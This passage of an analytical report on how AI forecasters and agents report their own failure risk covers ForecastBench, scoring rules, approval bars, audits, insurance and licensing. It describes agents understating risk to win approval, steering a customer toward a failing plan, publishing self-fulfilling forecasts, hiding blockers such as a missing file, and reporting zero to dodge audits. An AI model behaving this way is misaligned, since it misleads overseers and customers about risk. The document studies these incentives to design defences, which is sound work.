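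In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment objected that those forecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise often. It also objected that the AI systems might be copying market prices, since ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent price for each market question and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Both points are relevant, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasting.

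Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, analysed 423,396 forecasts on market questions. ForecastBench's own basic models answered the same questions with and without the market price. They were scored on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 50. Without the price, they scored 51.5, barely above the constant forecast. With it, they scored 68.1, slightly below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying the price.

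ForecastBench subtracts the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's, so a negative result means that the forecaster beat the market. Among the strongest entries, Cassi's system scored −0.022 and the superforecasters scored −0.017, with wide, overlapping intervals. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The test uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer and somewhat more accurate than the price the forecasters saw, although Dominus describes the result as losing to the price they saw. Against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a forecaster who simply copied it.

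The human forecasters had also seen the market prices, and some of their written explanations refer to them. Copying the prices therefore gives the AI systems no special advantage, but both groups' scores depend heavily on the market. The comparison is also weak because the superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved market questions, all from July 2024, while some AI entries have answered about 3,000 later ones. Dominus found that correcting for the mix of easy and hard questions hardly changed the humans' score, though no correction can show how they would have done in teams.

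The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard for systems that can search for information themselves. The institute had already disclosed that seeing the price was an advantage, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

In the summer 2026 tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The latest result is not evidence that they are still ahead as a team (p = 0.935), though four of the ten individually beat every bot. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, now considers language models close to the best humans (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), having argued a year earlier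 that they could not compete.

For an agent's report on its own failures, the dependence on market prices matters more than the comparison with humans, because no market prices the chance that an agent will delete a customer's database tonight. The basic models' score of 51.5 may better indicate how well such a report would score than the headline result does, although those models also lacked the search tools that stronger systems use.

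### Errors in the other direction

Models are sometimes underconfident. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged Kaddour and colleagues' coding runs at the three-quarter mark, its average stated chance of success was 17 per cent, but 27 per cent of the runs succeeded. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), most models were overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. But when the prompt presented the forecast as part of a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave about a 50 per cent chance to events that happened about 80 per cent of the time. Wording alone can therefore change the direction of the error.

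*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (FutureSearch, 2026) describes a forecast by Claude Opus 4.6 of whether turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election would exceed 1.3 million. The model multiplied the primary turnout of 1.1 million by the usual ratio of 1.22 to get 1.34 million, but then called the ratio unstable and gave a 25 per cent chance. Turnout was above 2 million. The model also gave an 8 per cent chance to a UN Security Council ceasefire resolution, which passed in the way it had described, and 10 per cent to contact between the US and Venezuelan governments, which took place weeks later.

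These cases come from an audit of 130 of the model's worst forecasts, so they can't show how common the problem is. About 8 in 100 honest forecasts of 8 per cent should come true, so one coming true is weak evidence of the problem. It is better evidence that the model's stated probability was lower than its own analysis seemed to support. However, an estimate of 1.34 million is only just above the threshold and would not have justified near certainty.

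The model was underconfident in predicting that something unusual would happen. If the unusual event were a large loss, the same underconfidence would lead the model to understate the risk, so its report would not be cautious.

### Forecasts below 2 per cent

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Gemini gave an average chance of success of 99 per cent before starting work, which means a 1 per cent chance of failure. It failed in 78 of the 100 tasks. A model can therefore report a tiny risk when the real one is large. The study doesn't show what risks models report when failure is rare, because no model completed more than 35 per cent of the tasks.

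Studies of world events include more unlikely outcomes, but usually group them too broadly in their results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) evaluated models on 1,367 events and found that OpenAI's o3 was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. A bin from 0 to 10 per cent can hide large errors. If every event in the bin has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and a model forecasts 1 per cent for half of them and 9 per cent for the rest, its average forecast is correct even though half its forecasts understate the risk fivefold.

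By Dominus's count, half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100 per cent, which is about 1,500 questions for the systems that have answered the most. If the unlikely outcome had a 2 per cent chance in each question, about 30 would happen, enough to detect a large error. At 0.1 per cent, only one or two would. Dominus's analysis puts all these questions in one group, and a system could do well on them by repeating the market price.

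The comparison with humans provides almost no evidence about how well either group judges a 2 per cent risk. At most 28 of the superforecasters' 57 questions were near-certain. If each of those had a 2 per cent chance of a surprise, there would be at least a 57 per cent chance of seeing none. Humans and machines could therefore score equally on ForecastBench and still differ greatly in how well they judge such risks.

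The average Brier score reveals little about how well a forecaster predicts rare events, because they have so little weight in it. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50 per cent chance of a yes and 50 with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who answers the 5 per cent questions perfectly but gives 50 per cent on all the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who gives 5 per cent on every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50 per cent questions gets a better (lower) score of 0.099.

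Errors in the recorded outcomes also limit how well stated risks can be checked. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5 per cent when an AI search tool determines what happened. For events with a true probability of 0.1 per cent, such errors would make an honest forecaster seem to understate the risk, as with the mistaken judge in the section on measuring rare failures.

Tests on past events can make near-zero forecasts look better than they are. Suppose an evaluator in 2025 collects old questions whose answers are now known, including one from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could only be known by 2025 if it was no. A model can infer this and answer zero without any forecasting skill. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10 per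 cent in another, could be inferred in this way. ForecastBench largely avoids the problem by asking about future events.

Good average calibration therefore does not show that a model is honest about rare harm. These studies also do not test forecasts of how large a loss would be. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which would test one of the two numbers in the joint score. Tail calibration also requires checking the losses beyond a high quantile, which would take a much longer record.

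### Failures that a report leaves out

An agent can give a reasonable probability of success and still fail to mention something that went wrong. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

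A probability score doesn't reliably penalise an agent for hiding a failure. Suppose an agent summarises customer records, and in 1 task out of 20 a file is missing, but the agent writes the summary anyway and doesn't mention the gap. If the evaluator checks only that a summary exists, all 20 tasks count as successes, and the agent scores best by reporting a 100 per cent chance of success every time, even when a file is missing.

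If the evaluator notices the missing file, the Brier score works better, but it still assesses only the stated probability. An agent that states a 0 per cent chance of success when the file is missing and 100 per cent otherwise gets a perfect score of 0, whether or not it tells the customer why. The explanation may be more useful than the probability, since a customer who knows which file is missing can supply it and rerun the task.

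An evaluator can measure omissions separately by removing a file and checking whether the agent's final message mentions that it is missing. The share of messages that fail to mention it is an ordinary failure rate. This rate covers only the obstacles the evaluator thought to create, and an agent that recognises the test may disclose more than it would in normal use.

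## When the report also decides what happens

A proper score makes honest reporting the best strategy only if the reporter gains nothing else from its report. An AI agent that reports a low failure probability may also get permission to work unsupervised, and a developer that does so may get its product approved.

### Approval and the stricter bar

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma analyse an agent that receives both rewards. The agent knows its true failure probability $q$ and reports $p$, and the approver lets it act if $p$ is no higher than a bar $b$. Let $g$ be the value of approval to the agent, measured in points of the score. The agent then chooses the report that minimises

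$$D(q,p)-g\cdot\mathbf{1}\{p\le b\},$$

where $D$ is the divergence, the expected score lost by reporting $p$ when the truth is $q$.

For the Brier score, $D$ is $(p-q)^2$. Suppose the agent gains 0.09 from approval and the approver is willing to accept failure probabilities up to 60 per cent. If the approver sets the threshold at 60 per cent, an agent that fails 85 per cent of the time will report 60 per cent, because the lie lowers its expected score by 0.0625 and approval adds 0.09. Every agent with a failure probability below 90 per cent will be approved.

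The approver can fix this by setting the bar at 30 per cent. An agent that fails 60 per cent of the time would lose 0.3² = 0.09 in expected score by reporting 30 per cent, which equals the value of approval. Riskier agents would lose more than they gain by doing this, so they report honestly and fail to qualify. Agents between 30 and 60 per cent report 30 per cent and qualify. The approver makes the same decisions as if it knew every agent's true probability, although many of the reports are false.

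In general, if $t$ is the highest failure probability the approver would accept, the right bar solves $D(t,b)=g$. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this works for every strictly proper score, as long as a solution exists, and that the approver doesn't need to know how common unsafe agents are. But the approver can't also get honest reports without a further payment or charge, because only approval rules that ignore the report keep honesty optimal for every agent.

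### A bar for rare failures

Suppose that letting an agent act saves $100 when the task goes well and costs $9,900 when it fails. Approval is worthwhile if the failure probability is below 1 per cent, so $t=0.01$. Under the Brier score, the bar $b$ must satisfy $(0.01-b)^2=g$, where $g$ is the agent's gain from approval. Reports can't go below zero, so an agent at the 1 per cent limit can lose at most 0.01² = 0.0001 by understating its risk. If approval is worth more than that to the agent, no bar works. With a gain of 0.01, for example, every agent with a failure probability below 10 per cent would be willing to report zero to get approval.

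The log score has no such ceiling, because the expected cost of reporting zero is infinite. With a gain of 0.01, the bar solves

$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{b}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{1-b}=0.01.$$

At $b=0.00159$, the first term is 0.0184 and the second is −0.0084, so they sum to 0.0100. The approver should therefore accept only reports of about 0.16 per cent or less. If it accepted reports of up to 1 per cent, it would approve agents with failure probabilities up to about 2.7 per cent.

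Clipping restores a cap on how much an agent can lose by lying. With a floor of 1 in 1,000, the cap is 0.014 for an agent at the 1 per cent limit. The table gives the largest gain from approval that each score can offset.

| Score | Accept up to 1 in 100 | Accept up to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Log, clipped at 1 in 1,000 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Log, clipped at 1 in a million | 0.082 | 0.0059 |
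| Log, clipped at 1 in a billion | 0.151 | 0.0128 |
| Log, not clipped | No limit | No limit |

Even without clipping, the absence of a limit helps little when the gain is large. If an agent earns one point for a task it can do only with approval, its gain is about 1, and the bar under the log score would be a reported failure probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶. The developer would do better to reduce the reward for getting approval or increase the weight on accuracy, either of which would lower $g$. Lovén and Tarkoma recommend these changes for high-stakes uses.

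If the gain stays above the ceiling, the approver can approve only a random share of the agents that report the floor or less. With a gain of 0.02 and a floor of 1 in 1,000, approving 70 per cent of them reduces the expected gain to the ceiling of 0.014. Under the Brier score and a gain of 0.01, the approver could approve only 1 per cent of the agents that report zero, so it would reject nearly every safe agent.

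The approver also doesn't need a sudden cutoff. In the log-score example, it could approve every report of 0.16 per cent or less and none above 0.35 per cent, with the chance of approval falling in a straight line in between. A gentler slope wouldn't work, because some agents just under the 1 per cent limit would then do better by accepting a lower chance of approval.

The approver needs to know $g$. If it assumes a gain of 0.01 and the true gain is 0.02, the bar of 0.16 per cent lets through agents that fail up to 1.5 per cent of the time. If the true gain is 0.1, it lets through agents that fail up to about 4.3 per cent of the time. The model also covers only a single decision about a single yes/no outcome, and it assumes the agent has found its best report, which training may not achieve.

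A stricter bar leads to the right decision, but some agents still understate their risk. All agents with true failure probabilities between 0.16 and 1 per cent report 0.16 per cent, so an insurer that based its premiums on the reports would charge those near 1 per cent about a sixth of their expected losses. A cluster of reports at the bar shows that agents are understating their risk, but not by how much in each case.

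An insurer that needs the true number could use a scoring rule that compensates for the reporter's stake in the decision. Boutilier introduced both such rules and this kind of reporter in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011). In the approval problem, the rule charges the agent exactly $g$ whenever it is approved, so accuracy is its only reason to prefer one report over another. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that an agent can't pay this charge if it has no budget and its training has already fixed its rewards. A company could pay, but the charge would equal the whole value of being approved.

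### Forecasts that change the action taken

In that model, the agent gets a score even when the approver rejects its task. The approver therefore has to find out how rejected tasks would have gone, perhaps by running them in an isolated copy of the system. If the approver scores only the tasks it approves, the agent can make false claims about the others without risk to its score.

Suppose an agent offers two plans for moving a customer's database. The careful plan fails 20 per cent of the time and the reckless plan always fails. The customer follows the plan with the lower reported failure probability, then scores the agent's report on that plan alone using the Brier score, where lower is better. If the agent is honest, the customer follows the careful plan and the agent's expected score is 0.16. If the agent reports 100 per cent for the careful plan and 99 per cent for the reckless one,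 the customer follows the reckless plan, it fails, and the agent scores 0.0001. The agent therefore gets a better score by steering the customer to the plan that always fails.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) gives the reason: only one decision gets made, so only one of the forecasts ever meets an outcome. The expected score is

$$\sum_i d_i\,\mathbb{E}[S_i],$$

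where $d_i$ is the probability that the customer takes action $i$ after seeing the reports, and $S_i$ is the score that applies if it does. A report can lower this sum by changing the $d_i$ instead of by being accurate.

A decision scoring rule removes that possibility by giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance, so the $d_i$ cancel. If the customer follows the plan with the lower reported risk 99 times out of 100 and the other plan once, the honest agent's expected score is still 0.16, but the dishonest agent's rises to 0.80. Lovén and Tarkoma credit Chen and colleagues with the proof that strict properness requires every action to have some chance, so the customer must sometimes carry out a plan it expects to fail. That may be acceptable on a copy of the database, but not on the real one. Making the random choice rarer doesn't remove the difficulty,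 because the score for that choice has to grow in proportion.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes using competition to avoid the random choice. Two forecasters report on every action, and each receives the difference between its own score and its rival's. The user follows an "optimistic" rule, choosing the action with the best forecast from either of them. If both forecasters in the database example tell the lie that leads to the reckless plan, each gets a difference of zero. If one of them switches to an honest report, its 20 per cent for the careful plan is now the lowest forecast, so the customer follows that plan. The honest forecaster then has an expected score of 0.16 and the other has 0.80, where lower is better, so two forecasters who each want to win won't both keep telling the lie.

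The forecasters must compete with each other. If a developer trains two copies of a model on their combined reward, the differences in their scores always add up to zero, so honest reports earn no more than dishonest ones. Competition also depends on forecasts of what would follow each action. If a forecaster's public statement can change the event directly, the forecaster can win by making its own forecast come true.

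*Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) considers several advisers who care which option is chosen, such as which flood barrier to build. It keeps a strictly proper payment for each adviser but lets the decision rule differ from the one the decision maker would use if the reports were honest. The stricter bar for approval is a simple example of this.

### Forecasts that change the event

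Suppose a monitoring system forecasts whether a payment service will collapse this week. If it publishes 10 per cent, customers stay and the probability is 10 per cent. If it publishes 99 per cent, customers withdraw their money and the probability becomes 99 per cent. Either forecast is correct once published. But the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.09 for the first and 0.0099 for the second, so a system trained on that score would learn to cause the collapse by publishing 99 per cent.

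A forecast can also make itself wrong. Suppose operators add safeguards whenever an agent reports a failure probability above 1 per cent, and the true probability is 0.1 per cent with the safeguards and 5 per cent without them. No single report can then be correct. Under the Brier score, the agent does best by reporting just over 1 per cent, which triggers the safeguards but matches neither probability. The operators should ask for both probabilities. This turns the problem into the choice between two actions, and they can then occasionally test the system without safeguards in a simulation.

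### Audits that depend on the report

An evaluator with a limited budget may want to check the reports that sound most worrying. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* how this can reward models for staying silent. They asked language models how much each part of a question had influenced the answer, then changed some parts and counted how often the answer changed. They computed a Brier score for each part they checked.

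Even an honest report usually gets a penalty, because the evaluator compares it with a noisy estimate. If the true influence is $\Delta$ and the evaluator makes $n$ changes, the average penalty for an honest report is $\Delta(1-\Delta)/n$. If the chance of a check rises with the reported influence, a model can avoid that penalty by reporting zero. An idealised agent that computed its best report reported zero for 37 per cent of the parts. With an added bonus for each part reported and checked, the agent instead claimed influence for parts that had none.

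Zhang and colleagues recommend reserving some of the budget for checks that don't depend on the report. With 10 per cent reserved, the idealised agent reported about 98 per cent of the parts truthfully. Five commercial models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, also switched between hiding influence and reporting it when they saw a table of the payoffs. They switched much less when they saw only a description of the audit rule, so the evidence that the incentive exists is stronger than the evidence that current models discover it by themselves.

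A small reserve of random checks is not enough for rare failures. Suppose the evaluator always tests an agent that reports a risk, and tests an agent that reports zero with probability $\alpha$. Each test consists of $n$ runs, and the score is the squared distance from the observed failure rate. For a true failure probability $q$, honesty beats a report of zero only if

$$\alpha>\frac{1-q}{nq+1-q}.$$

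With a failure probability of 1 per cent and three runs per test, the evaluator would have to check 97 per cent of the agents that report zero. Checking 10 per cent would be enough only with about 900 runs per test. Many of the influences in Zhang and colleagues' study were probably close to zero or one, where the noise is small, which would explain why checking 10 per cent worked so well there.

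The evaluator can avoid the problem by dividing each penalty by the probability of the audit, as a decision scoring rule does with actions. If an agent reports zero and has a 10 per cent chance of being audited, it receives ten times the usual penalty when an audit happens. Its expected penalty is the same as if the audit were certain, so it gains nothing by trying to avoid one.

### Reporters that dislike risk

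*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* gives an example in which an analyst believes a project has a 75 per cent chance of success. Under a quadratic payment, the honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50 per cent earns 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50 per cent, giving up 6.25 on average for a certain payment.

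When failures are rare, the same caution makes a reporter overstate the danger. For example, suppose a company would accept a sure loss of 0.62 to avoid a 50 per cent chance of losing 1, and is charged one unit per point of score. If it believes the failure probability is 1 per cent, its best report is about 2.5 per cent under the Brier score and 9.1 per cent under the log score. Overstatement may suit a safety regulator, but it makes a cautious developer look more dangerous than a less cautious one with the same product.

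If the evaluator knows the company's attitude to risk, it can transform the charges. For this company, charging $\ln(1+S)$, where $S$ is the Brier score, makes the honest report best again. But a company that doesn't mind risk would respond to the same charge by reporting about 0.5 per cent, half the true figure. In the paper, Liu and Saona prove that a rule that works for every degree of this kind of risk aversion can reveal at most whether the failure is more or less likely than not, which everyone already knows when the failure is rare.

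They also describe an earlier solution, paying with the chance of a fixed prize instead of with money. The reporter wins the prize with probability $1-S$, and it wants the highest chance of winning whatever its attitude to risk. When the failure probability is 1 per cent, though, an honest report is only slightly more likely to win than a report of zero (99.01 per cent against 99 per cent). The log score would give a stronger incentive near zero, but the evaluator would have to clip it to turn it into a probability, and clipping limits how large a gain from approval the score can offset.

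A developer must also have a reason to find out the risk. Liu and Saona find that when payments are limited to a fixed range, the strongest incentive for research comes from a rule that pays the same for every report below the prior estimate. If everyone's prior estimate is 1 in 100, that rule gives a developer a reason to learn whether its system is safer than average, but no reason to report whether the risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000.

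### A predictor with no stake in the answer

A developer could try to train a predictor that gains nothing from approval, instead of correcting for that gain. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training on a fixed set of data, with no reward that depends on what happens after anyone uses the predictions. The developer also must not choose between versions based on their results in use. The developer can record those results as data for a later training run, but the current predictor never gains or loses from them. Hathidara's training on live attempts would break this rule, because the agent's own actions affected the outcomes used to reward it.

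The data also separate facts from claims. "The database is secure" becomes "the vendor wrote that the database is secure", and the predictor estimates whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the predictor from just repeating what people say, including what they say to get their way. A separate program makes the decisions and queries the predictor about the consequences. If giving an answer would raise the estimated odds of harm too far above the odds with no answer, the program withholds it.

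This design can solve the payment-service problem. The predictor estimates what would happen if the system published each possible forecast, and finds that forecasts of 10 and 99 per cent would each come true. The program then chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect, such as picking the one that leads to less harm. If no forecast would come true, the program chooses one that comes close.

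The safety argument is that training does not systematically favour a predictor that manipulates people. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of getting a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers: the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and the factor by which training could increase that share by accident. If the share were 1 in a million and the factor 100, the bound would be 1 in 10,000. They give reasons to think both numbers are small, but nobody has measured either for a real system.

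Bengio and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. A capable system might learn to make the world easier to predict, since that would reduce its errors. They reply that a fixed data set gives no reward for this. A goal-seeking process might also arise inside the model by chance. They answer that it would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which would be rare and would usually raise the training error. A harder objection is that the model's answers may not reflect everything it has learned. Requiring it to state the intermediate claims behind an answer helps only with knowledge it can put into words, and they accept that this problem is not fully solved.

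The proposal also lists requirements for sorting facts from claims but gives no finished method. Its guarantee excludes honest mistakes caused by limited data or computing power. It covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, so it does not apply to an agent that deletes a database after one modest misjudgment. A company that kept whichever predictor got the most products approved would restore the incentive that the training was meant to remove.

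### What rewards a developer for honesty

A company can gain far more from approval than from any score. Suppose approval is worth $10 million and the regulator accepts a failure probability of up to 1 per cent. Understating a risk loses points only when the system fails, so to deter a false report, a failure after one has to cost the company at least $1 billion more than a failure after an honest report. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the difference has to be at least $10 billion. Penalties this large do little to deter a company that can't pay them.

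Other arrangements reward different things at different times:

| Arrangement | What determines the payment | When the developer pays or gains |
|---|---|---|
| Proper score | Accuracy of the stated risk | After the outcome, or after an independent estimate |
| Liability | Harm that a court attributes to the developer | After the harm, often years later |
| Insurance | The insurer's estimate of the risk | Before the harm, at each renewal |
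| Licence with a stake | Results of tests or monitored use | As the results arrive |

Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm, but not necessarily to report the risk. A written estimate of 1 per cent could help a future plaintiff show that the company knew of the danger. Laws against false statements, such as the one in Senate Bill 53, encourage honest reporting, but a vague statement may satisfy them. Like a score, liability also becomes a weaker incentive when the damages exceed what the company owns.

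Insurers charge for risk before anything goes wrong. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report written partly by insurers, recommends basing premiums on performance tests, safeguards and the design of the system. If premiums depended on the risk a developer reported, the developer would have an incentive to understate it, so the insurer needs its own evidence. At present, honest reporting often earns no discount, because most of the risk from AI agents falls under general policies that don't mention it, and insurers haven't priced it. Past claims are also a poor guide, because the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, according to the report's figures.

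Trout and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report severe incidents and letting them report others anonymously to a public database modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Anonymity removes some of the penalty for admitting a problem, but it also prevents anyone from using the report to score a particular company.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) designs licences that make a developer bet on its own compliance. The developer pays an entry fee and chooses a licence from a menu. Each licence sets how much the developer may earn, depending on the test results. On average, a developer that breaks the rules can't recover its fee from any licence, while a compliant developer can recover it from at least one licence.

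Suppose the rule requires a failure probability below 1 per cent. In one such licence, permitted earnings start at the amount of the fee. Each successful test multiplies them by 1.009 and each failure by 0.109. A developer whose system fails exactly 1 per cent of the time breaks even on average, since 0.99 × 1.009 + 0.01 × 0.109 = 1. If the true rate is 0.1 per cent, permitted earnings grow by about 0.8 per cent per test on average. After 500 tests, they are 88 times the fee with no failures and 9.5 times the fee with one, up to the regulator's maximum. A developer that is less sure of its system can choose a smaller stake, so its choice reveals something about the failure rate it expects.

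Singh and colleagues prove that such a menu exists only if the set of forbidden loss distributions is closed and convex. Convexity means that a lottery between two forbidden systems must also be forbidden. The expected payment for a lottery is the average of the payments for its parts, so if neither system could recover the fee, the lottery can't either. Some natural requirements fail this condition. Suppose a system may fail in at most 1.5 per cent of coding tasks and at most 1.5 per cent of payment tasks. One system fails in 2 per cent of coding tasks and no payment tasks, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a coin toss between them fails in 1 per cent of each and complies.

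Although expected shortfall can't be scored alone, a limit on it passes this test if losses have a known maximum, because mixing never lowers expected shortfall below the average of the parts. The licence can use the reserve cost from the joint score. The developer chooses a reserve $v$, and its permitted earnings rise or fall each week with the limit minus $a(v,y)$. If a system is over the limit, no reserve brings its average cost below the limit. The agent in the example week, with an expected shortfall of 208, could pass a limit of 300 with a reserve of 10. But the permitted earnings would grow slowly, because the stake has to be small enough that a week with a loss of 1,000 wouldn't wipe them out.

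The licences still require evidence about the failures themselves. If the limit is 1 in a million, a successful test can raise permitted earnings by only about one part in a million, so the developer needs about 3 million successes to multiply its fee by 20. For catastrophes of the size that Senate Bill 53 covers, we cannot wait for as many outcomes as a licence or a score would require.

Ordinary insurance also struggles with such harms, because the losses may arrive together. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80 per cent of deployments depend on three model providers, so one defect could affect thousands of policies at once. They suggest covering the most extreme cases with a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers, bonds whose investors lose money if a catastrophe happens, special liability rules and government support. In a mutual, each developer would share the cost of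 the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to check their risk reports before anything went wrong.
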